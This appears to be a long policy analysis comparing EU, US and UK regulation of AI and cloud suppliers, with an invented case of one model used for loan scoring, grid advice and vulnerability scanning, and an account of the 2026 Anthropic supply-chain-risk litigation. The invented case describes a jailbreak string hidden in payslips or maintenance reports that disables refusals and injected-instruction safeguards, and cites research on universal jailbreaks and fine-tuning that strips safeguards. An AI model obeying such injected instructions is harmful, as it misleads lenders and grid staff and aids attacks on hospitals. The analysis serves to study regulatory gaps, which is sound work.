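Many of the same suppliers are on both lists, so British and EU regulators could give one company conflicting instructions. The regulators signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes it as covering coordination and information sharing, so each side still makes its own decisions.

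### No specialist AI developer is on either list

As of early December 2026, neither regime had designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is on both lists and makes its own models, but the authorities designated its cloud business.

This may change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, gave no timetable but said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. DORA lets suppliers request designation, which a developer might want as a mark of reliability or in the hope that banks would ask fewer questions of a company that EU authorities inspect.

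British MPs wanted faster action and asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters. With less than four weeks left, the Treasury has met the request for cloud companies but not for specialist AI developers.

The criteria are harder to apply to a model developer than to a cloud company. They count reliance for critical functions, so a chatbot that drafts emails in every bank in Europe might count for little. In the 2026 British survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important. Replacing a model can also be easier than moving a bank's records to another cloud, because many programs can send the same question to a different developer. But a bank that has tested one model for fraud detection would have to repeat the tests on its replacement. A developer that most banks reach through other companies' software may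 be the hardest to identify, and the subcontractor entries in the registers are the only systematic way to find it.

Designation would bring a model developer under supervision for only part of the risk. The FCA says British oversight covers the resilience of the services a supplier provides to finance. That would suit cases where a developer's service went down or its customers' data leaked. But if an update made a model reject sound loan applications at 40 banks, the rules on operational incidents probably would not apply, because the service would be running and the data would be safe. DORA refers to the quality of a supplier's services as well as their security, which gives an EU overseer a little more room to act. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover other dangers, and they don't require the AI Office to find out which banks rely on a model.

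The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) links the two kinds of risk. It points to recent incidents in which people struggled to control AI agents, and warns that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. Supervisors who check only whether a service stays up would miss much of these risks.

### Hospitals and power companies on the same cloud

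A hospital that keeps its patient records in the same data centre as a bank's accounts benefits when the financial overseer makes the cloud company fix a fault there, but that benefit is accidental. In the UK, the regulators may look only at "the systemic services provided to the financial sector", according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In the EU, the overseer's recommendations go to the supplier and to financial supervisors. Nobody has to tell the hospital that the overseer found a weakness, or that the supplier refused to fix it.

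Large cloud companies have general security duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and hospitals and power companies have to manage the risks from their suppliers. A health regulator is therefore in roughly the same position as bank supervisors were before DORA. It can examine each hospital's arrangements, but it has no register showing how many hospitals depend on one company. DORA lets financial supervisors consult the NIS2 authorities before ordering a suspension, but doesn't require them to.

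If every sector copied DORA, regulators could miss a widely used supplier because too few firms in any one sector relied on it. Suppose health, energy, water and transport regulators each designated any supplier that at least a tenth of their firms relied on. An AI developer that served 8% of the firms in each sector would escape designation everywhere, even if its failure would stop thousands of essential services on the same day. Only an authority that could combine the registers of several sectors would spot this. The registers would have to use the same format and identify suppliers in the same way, which is much easier to arrange before the sectors design their own.

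The British government proposed in November 2025 to let the regulators of essential services designate critical suppliers too. That would give a health or energy regulator direct power over a supplier, which is an improvement on inspecting the supplier's customers. However, each regulator would still start from the needs of its own sector.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report recommending that the US government designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA, the cybersecurity agency, in charge of protecting models and data centres. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, tools and resources. This would help defend an AI supplier against hackers, but a hospital that relies on the supplier would gain no say over how it ran its service. CISA may also lack the staff for the work if Congress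 approves the proposed cuts to its outreach.

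## Taking one general-purpose model through the EU, US and UK regimes

Financial supervisors can now inspect some of the suppliers that banks share, but a general-purpose AI model also has customers outside finance, some overseen by a different regulator and some by none. This section uses an invented example to trace a single weakness in one model through the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

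Suppose a Californian company trains a general-purpose model with about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it worldwide. A bank adapts the model to score loan applicants. A software company builds it into a program that advises the staff who run an electricity grid, for example by warning them when a power line is close to overload. A security firm uses it to find flaws in its clients' software so that the clients can fix them before hackers find them.

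The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. Then someone discovers a string of characters that switches off both safeguards. A loan applicant hides the string in a payslip, along with an instruction to give a high score. An attacker puts it in a maintenance report, and the grid program tells staff that an overloaded line is safe. A hacker who has stolen a login from the security firm uses the string to direct the flaw-finding program at a hospital.

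Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several systems fail together. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether ideas like this could help judge the strength of an AI model's safeguards. Suppose the model's safeguards normally stop 99% of attacks and a filter added by the bank stops 90% of the rest, so that one attack in 1,000 succeeds. Once attackers know the string, the model stops no attacks, and 100 in 1,000 succeed. If the bank's filter runs on the same model, the string may defeat the filter too, and all 1,000 succeed.

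Customers can add better filters or stop using the model, but only the developer can repair it. An enforcer with power over the developer could therefore help all three customers at once.

### The EU has separate rules for the model and its uses

Training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office enforces these duties and can require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its access to a model can include the source code.

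An order to repair the safeguards would protect all three customers, but the AI Office would probably justify it by citing the danger of hacking. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A string that lets a few people cheat a bank doesn't clearly fall under any of these. If the weakness affected only loan scores, the AI Office might have little reason to step in.

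The programs built on the model fall into different classes. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that credit scoring is a listed high-risk use. The bank has to class its own program as high-risk and can't opt out, because a credit score profiles the applicant. The bank's national financial supervisor will enforce the resulting duties from December 2027. Until then, the supervisor has to rely on older law, such as the rules on consumer credit and technology risk.

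In the European Union, the grid program is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the July amendments, the test is whether its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Warnings about overloaded lines meet this test, even though staff decide how to respond, but forecasts that help the operator buy cheaper power generally do not.

Finding flaws in software is not on the list. Recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. The security firm's program could do great harm to strangers, yet its duties are the lightest of the three. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, may require the firm to protect its logins, which would make the theft less likely, but it does not require anyone to test what the program could do if misused.

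### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act determines who has the provider's duties when one company changes what another has built. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

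If the bank turns an office chatbot into a loan scorer, for example, it replaces the developer as the provider of that system. The developer must then help the bank comply, unless it ruled out such a change in a disclaimer. The July amendments added that this help includes telling the bank about known limitations and failure modes, which would cover the string if the developer knew about it.

Article 25(4) may help a bank whose supplier relies on such a disclaimer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement on information and technical access with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool or component for it, and it makes no exception for suppliers with a disclaimer. However, it leaves the details to the two companies, and a small bank has little bargaining power against a leading AI developer. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which would be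 most useful to such customers.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after a customer fine-tunes it. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that the customer becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Here, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 17,000 times the 10²¹ the bank would use to fine-tune the model on its old loan files. The bank is therefore responsible for the loan program, and the developer remains responsible for the model.

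This division works well if fine-tuning teaches the model about loans and leaves its safeguards alone. But fine-tuning can easily undo safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. If the bank weakened the safeguards by accident, its supervisor would have to work out which company caused the problem before anyone could order that company to fix it.

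Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The bank is a fine-tuner, an integrator and a deployer, so it at least holds all three sets of duties itself. The grid program is harder because its duties are split between the software company that integrates the model and the grid operator that uses the result. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that companies must anticipate which changes will bring new duties. When it appeared in June, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on Article 25.

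### When the developer builds the program itself

If the model's developer also builds the program, the enforcer can change, because Article 75, as amended in July, makes the AI Office the only supervisor in most cases. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that financial institutions provide.

| Program | Enforcer if the customer builds it | Enforcer if the model's developer builds it |
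|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | National financial supervisor | AI Office for the developer, financial supervisor for the bank that uses the program |
| Grid advice | National authority | National authority |
| Finding software flaws | National authority, with few duties to enforce | AI Office, with few duties to enforce |

The developer is not a financial institution, so under Article 75 as worded, the AI Office would supervise a loan program that the developer sold to banks. National supervisors would still oversee the banks' own duties as users. If the string corrupted loan scores, a national supervisor could tell its banks to stop relying on the program but could not order the developer to repair it.

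The supervisor could ask the AI Office to act instead. The request would have to name the company, describe the suspected breach and go through the country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't. It can act earlier on its own initiative, but doesn't have to.

When the AI Office supervises a system, it can enter premises, seal records and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €13.7 million a day, five times the maximum under DORA for a critical supplier with the same turnover.

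Article 75 also covers general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that a customer could use directly to score loans. Under paragraph 2 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*), a national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the rules must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the other national authorities.

### How a warning would travel

Suppose the grid program fails first, the high-risk duties already apply, and the failure causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the power supply.

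1. The software company has at most two days to report the incident to the national authority.
2. The authority must notify the Commission immediately.
3. The AI Office can question the developer, test the model and order a repair.
4. The bank finds out if the developer, an authority or the press tells it.

The last step is the weak one. Developers must give documents about their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on those models. But the Act's minimum list of contents covers matters such as intended tasks, licences and input formats, and doesn't include newly discovered weaknesses. If the grid's staff noticed the bad advice in time, there might be no serious incident to report, so the warning process might never start.

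Information collected under one law can also be unusable under another. Under the July amendments, information the AI Office collects while supervising systems can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. An energy regulator could use that information in an AI Act case, but not to enforce the NIS2 security rules on the same company.

A national authority that can't get information about a model from its developer can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. That is quick for a regulator, but slow when the problem is a string of characters that anyone can copy from an online forum.

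The bank can also complain about the developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A rejected loan applicant cannot use the AI Office's public complaint tool against the bank, because the tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). An independent researcher who discovered the string could use the tool only if the developer's own products had the same weakness, which they probably would.

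### What the AI Office asked in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to manage that risk. His firm represents such developers, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

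Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

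Some of these questions are relevant to the invented weakness. A developer that gives outsiders access is more likely to hear about the string, and one that monitors use is more likely to notice it spreading. But none of the questions she described were about which banks or grid operators depend on a model. Without that information, the AI Office could still order a repair, but it could not warn the customers and would find it harder to decide which of several defects to deal with first.

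The requests also suggest a gradual approach. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. Fines for breaking the underlying rules are a last resort. This is a reasonable way to start with companies that mostly cooperate, and it lets a small staff cover many developers. In an emergency, the AI Office would have to skip some of these steps.

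### American agencies can reach the bank and the grid

The United States has no federal law that sorts uses of AI by risk, so each agency has to work out whether its existing powers cover a program.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whatever software they use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can enforce it against the largest banks, other banking agencies against smaller ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against many lenders that are not banks. A bank does not break this law when an applicant uses the string to cheat its loan program. Bank examiners would more likely treat the case as poor risk management. A 1962 law also lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but they would first have to establish that the model's developer is such a company.

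FERC and NERC enforce the grid's cybersecurity standards. The supply chain standard is close to what the example needs, because it requires grid companies to have a process for getting their vendors to disclose known vulnerabilities in important systems. However, it applies to the grid company, not the vendor, and may not cover a program that only gives advice and runs in the cloud. The cybersecurity standards also don't set a minimum quality for an AI program's advice, since they are meant to protect computers from intruders.

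The security firm's program has no comparable supervisor. The Justice Department can prosecute the hacker after the attack on the hospital. The FTC could pursue the developer if it had advertised safeguards it knew did not work. Few other federal powers could be used against the developer because of the defect itself, and this one depends on what the developer had promised.

The government also runs voluntary reviews of the model itself. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages them and has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reviewers who found the string before release could persuade the developer to fix the problem, which would protect the bank, the grid and the hospital at once. But they can't require a fix, and a developer could refuse a review without breaking federal law. There is also no published procedure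 for passing results to the banking agencies or FERC. The June executive order, which includes a classified cyber test, prioritizes hacking, so reviewers might miss a weakness that affected only lending.

This arrangement may change. A White House task force on "super intelligence" has 120 days to recommend a policy, so its deadline should fall in late January 2027. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that the task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. That could help the agencies that already supervise the bank and the grid operator, but the security firm's program would still lack a supervisor unless one agency also took charge of models. Kupor also emphasizes outside audits and reports to company boards, because companies can be punished under securities law for misleading investors. An investor might sue over a false statement about the safeguards, but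 the hospital would have no claim under that law.

### Britain tests the model but cannot order a repair

Britain's AI Security Institute may be the public body in the example most likely to discover the string, because its staff regularly try to break models' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Finding one was getting harder, though, as its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

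The institute can tell the developer what it has found, and the developer decides what to do. The institute can't demand access to a model, order a repair, delay a release or fine anyone. No statute requires it to warn the regulators of firms that use the model. Developers give access voluntarily and might give less if the institute reported weaknesses in their models straight to several regulators.

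The regulators have powers over the firms they supervise. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires lenders to check that borrowers can afford a loan, and expects firms to deliver good outcomes for consumers. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to control the risks of the models they use, including those they buy. Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses grid companies and shares responsibility for their network security with the energy department. None of them has general authority over the model's developer, although the Treasury could bring the developer under financial supervision by designating it a critical third party.

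British financial rules also make named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that this assumes people can foresee and control the risks they answer for. In an AI supply chain, the developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while a bank knows how it will use the model but may not know those limitations. Commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing what they know, and some risks appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. A bank manager could therefore take every reasonable precaution and still approve a program that the string defeats.

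Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible, but would have regulation also take account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. That conclusion hardly favours Microsoft, which helped to fund the research. According to the same paper, the FCA's own Mills Review (2026) acknowledges a similar problem: when an AI system makes decisions, the regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible.

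No sector regulator covers the security firm's program. The police can investigate the hacker under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the National Cyber Security Centre can give advice but cannot enforce. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends security duties to companies that manage other firms' IT. Like NIS2, it covers a company's own defences, not what an AI model can do.

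The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. It does not appear to have introduced a bill by early December 2026, and in August the AI minister said he would consider compulsory testing, which suggests he had not yet decided to require it. The five principles in the 2023 white paper remain non-binding, although the government of the time expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond would have set up an AI authority whose tasks included looking for gaps between regulators, and such a search would quickly find the security firm. The bill has not become law.

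### Rules for uses and capabilities of models

The three regimes struggle with the example because most of their rules apply to a use, such as lending, while the weakness is in the model.

Rules are sensibly attached to uses because engineers traditionally judge a machine's safety in the place where it will work. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force around frail residents, while the same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy. McDermid and colleagues call this approach downstream safety, and use "upstream" for the tests that AI developers run on a model's general capabilities, such as its ability to help make a weapon.

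Testing a general-purpose model before release can't replace testing it in its downstream uses. A car industry standard lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but they have to consider every way a carmaker might use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, which might drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, so no test before release could establish that it is safe for all of them.

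Downstream rules have the opposite problem. A bank supervisor can see that loan scores have gone wrong, but it may be unable to examine or repair the model that produced them. If no regulator covers a use, a dangerous capability can go unexamined until somebody misuses it.

AI agents make the classes even harder to tell apart. In a single day, one assistant at an electricity company might check a customer's credit, advise the control room and scan the company's software for flaws. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents complicate the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many parties.

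### Is a technology with many uses a new problem?

In "Regulating Multifunctionality" (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese and computer scientist Colton Crum argue that a technology with many functions creates many different risks, so no single set of detailed instructions can fit it. A rule requiring software to strip hidden text from payslips would help the bank but not the hospital.

The usual flexible alternatives also have problems. A performance standard sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it, but the regulator has to be able to measure the result. A limit on the share of attacks that succeed, for instance, would depend on a list of known attacks and miss new ones. Legal liability leaves firms free to act as they choose until they cause harm, but a court would have to trace the harm back through the hacker, the security firm and the developer. Coglianese and Crum therefore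 favour management-based regulation, which requires firms to study their own risks, plan how to control them and keep the plan up to date. They argue that it has worked in other fields where firms and risks vary widely.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk are largely of this kind. The danger is that a firm produces good paperwork but weak safeguards. American grid companies identified few critical assets when they could choose their own method. The comparison is imperfect, because those companies were in effect deciding whether the rules applied to them, whereas a developer above the EU's threshold is already covered. But it shows why Coglianese and Crum also want regulators to have ample resources, skilled staff and constant vigilance, without which they could not tell a serious plan from a superficial one.

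A common reply is that sector regulators already handle technologies with many uses. No agency regulates software in general, but medicines regulators examine the software in pacemakers and aviation regulators examine the software in autopilots. The UK's 2023 white paper followed this reasoning when it proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology. The reply is convincing for lending, because a financial supervisor knows much better than a model tester what a fair loan decision looks like.

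But many older technologies have rules of their own as well as rules for their uses. Ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and an ingredient of explosives. In the EU, its manufacturers must register it and pass safety information to their customers, and separate rules restrict its sale to the public. Farm and transport regulators can then build on these shared rules.

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of computer systems use to keep records. Volunteers repaired it, and the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to protect their systems. Supporters of sector regulation can fairly say that this worked without a regulator for software components. But anyone could inspect and fix Log4j, whereas customers of a closed AI model have to wait for its developer to fix it. A body with authority over the developer would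 help those customers more than a separate regulator for each sector.

In all three regimes, sector regulators cover two of the three hypothetical uses, lending and the grid, but their powers do not extend to the model's developer. No sector regulator covers the third, the flaw-finding program, and only the EU has a body that could order the developer to make the model safer. The table assumes that the customers built their own programs and that the EU's high-risk duties apply.

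| Use | Regime | Who classifies | Who enforces | What nobody covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring loans | EU | The bank, using Annex III | National financial supervisor | A duty to warn the bank when the model fails in another sector |
| Scoring loans | US | Nobody, since lending law applies whatever the software | Banking agencies, the consumer bureau or the FTC | Repair of a weakness that breaks no lending law |
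| Scoring loans | UK | Nobody, since financial rules apply whatever the software | FCA and Prudential Regulation Authority | Repair by a developer that the Treasury has not designated |
| Advising the grid | EU | The software company, using the definition of a safety component | National authority | The quality of advice that has no safety purpose |
| Advising the grid | US | The grid company, using NERC's criteria for its computer systems | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC | The quality of the AI program's advice |
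| Advising the grid | UK | Nobody, for AI as such | Ofgem and the energy department | Repair of the model by its developer |
| Finding software flaws | EU | The developer and the Commission classify the model, and the program is not high-risk | AI Office, for the model | Checks on the program before someone misuses it |
| Finding software flaws | US | The NSA director, if the model passes the secret cyber threshold | The Justice Department, after an attack | A duty to repair the model |
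| Finding software flaws | UK | Nobody, though the AI Security Institute may test the model | The police, after an attack | A duty to repair the model |

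## Settling conflicts when agencies rate the same AI company differently

The developer in the invented example answered to too few authorities. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had the opposite problem, because different parts of the US government treated it or its models in incompatible ways. Anthropic challenged some of these decisions in court, which left an unusually full record of who decided what and who had to act on it.

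### A contract dispute leads to two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) in one of the company's two cases.

Anthropic's terms barred military customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could choose and attack targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

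On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply goods needed for national defence. The designation would imply that the company was too risky to use, while invoking the Act would imply that the government couldn't do without it. The Pentagon could answer that a valuable product can still come with conditions a military can't accept.

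In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations came on 3 March, under two statutes that give the risk similar names but define it differently.

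| | 2010 statute (section 3252) | 2018 statute (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the agency can exclude the supplier from | National security systems | Information technology that the agency or its contractors use |
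| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that its terms would constrain the armed forces beyond what the law requires, and that it had become hostile in the press. Michael was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, and on 4 March, the day after the designations, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Pentagon regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that his office had taken over the work for AI after a reorganisation. A negotiator who also assesses the risk may come to see a hard bargain as a threat,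 even if he acts in good faith.

Other agencies acted on the president's post without making their own risk findings. Lin found that eight, including the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours.

Contractors had to work out which instruction to follow, because Hegseth's post covered all business with Anthropic and the formal letters covered only Pentagon procurement. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's lawyers later told Lin a contractor could use Claude commercially and for work outside the Pentagon. By the time Lin suspended the orders, one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food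 and Drug Administration.

### Opposite interim rulings, and a new customer

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin suspended the two social media directives and the designation under the 2010 statute, finding that the company would probably win. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute.

The two courts had considered different questions. The appeals judges left the legal merits for later and weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Both rulings could be correct, but they gave agencies opposite instructions. GSA had restored Claude for its customers on 3 April, while the Pentagon could go on excluding it.

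The Pentagon also acted inconsistently with the label. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports that Lin cites said the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek to work with a company it believed to be an intolerable risk.

The NSA may have had a good reason to use Mythos. An agency may reasonably accept a risky supplier if its product is far better than the alternatives. The Pentagon had also allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, but only for products already in use, and Mythos was new. If the NSA had an exemption, other offices could have learned from a written record of it whether they could ask for one too.

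### The export controls of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export law lets Commerce restrict technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

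Anthropic had to cut off users to comply with the controls, and parts of the NSA reportedly then lost access to a model they were using. This was presumably a side effect, since export controls are aimed at foreign recipients. American export rules also cover the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company that can't quickly identify which users are foreign nationals may have to suspend a service more widely than the rules require. Commerce may not have known that the NSA relied on the model, or it may have known and accepted the loss. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

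One department treated Anthropic's models as too sensitive for some foreigners to access, another labelled the company a risk to the American military, and the NSA, an agency within that second department, wanted to use its product. These judgements are compatible in principle, since a model can be powerful enough to guard closely while its maker is an awkward supplier. But the agencies' instructions conflicted, because NSA analysts could not use a model they found valuable if another agency's order had switched it off.

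The June controls applied to particular models, so they are closer to a decision about what AI can do than the March designations, which arose from a dispute over terms of use. Nobody had measured a dangerous capability in Claude, and Lin records the government's concession that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The designations are therefore little evidence of how agencies would handle conflicting test results. Agencies could repeat a disputed test, but no test can establish how far a military should trust a supplier that sets conditions on use.

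### The case for each side

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set aside the designation under the 2010 statute, but she rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The government argues that commanders have to know a tool will do what they ask, and that a supplier that reserves a say over lawful uses makes this uncertain. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this argument. It noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the company's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The America First Policy Institute,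 which supported the government, published Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). Thayer agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology that a mission depends on. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer also cited a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

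Anthropic argues that stating its terms openly in a contract is the opposite of sabotage. It said that it couldn't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before use. It had also offered to help the military move to another supplier. Lin accepted this evidence, which the government did not rebut. She noted that the government's lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

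Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, so the dispute was over what the label adds to that power. The label also covers subcontractors, who might otherwise build Claude into a system they sell to the Pentagon. The government said that ordinary purchasing powers would not address this risk. Lin answered that the ordinary rules for barring contractors already cover most subcontracts above $45,000, except those for off-the-shelf products, and that the record contained no explanation of why those rules were inadequate.

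The courts disagreed partly because of differences in wording. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert, hostile acts. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control", so a supplier's motive did not matter. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 statute as aimed at deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that any contractor willing to enforce its licence terms could now count as a risk.

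The courts also disagreed about the events themselves, which differences in wording don't explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, while the majority in Washington found that it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. According to Lin, the dispute over the overseas operation consisted of a single remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and the company's chief executive then confirmed that he had no objection. She also found that the refusals involved a general commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two red lines on the Pentagon.

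Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by November, according to the latest accounts. Until it acts, Anthropic is a supply-chain risk to the Pentagon under one statute but not under the other, and civilian agencies may buy from it.

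### How the EU settles a disagreement between states

The EU AI Act has a procedure for national authorities that disagree about whether an AI system may stay on the market. Article 79 covers the national measure, and Article 81 covers the dispute over it.

1. An authority that finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules gives the company at most 15 working days to correct it.
2. If the company doesn't, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, describing the breach, the risk and the company's arguments.
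3. The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the other states must act too.
4. If a state objects, or the Commission thinks that the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company. It must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.
5. If the Commission upholds the measure, every state must take the system off its market or restrict it. If not, the state that acted must withdraw its measure.

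Suppose the Dutch authority bans a recruitment program and notifies the other authorities on 1 March 2028, and the Irish authority objects on 31 May. The Commission must decide within six months of the notification, by 1 September, so the late objection leaves it only three months. Until it decides, the program stays banned in the Netherlands and on sale in Ireland. The Act has no rule for what happens if the Commission misses its deadline.

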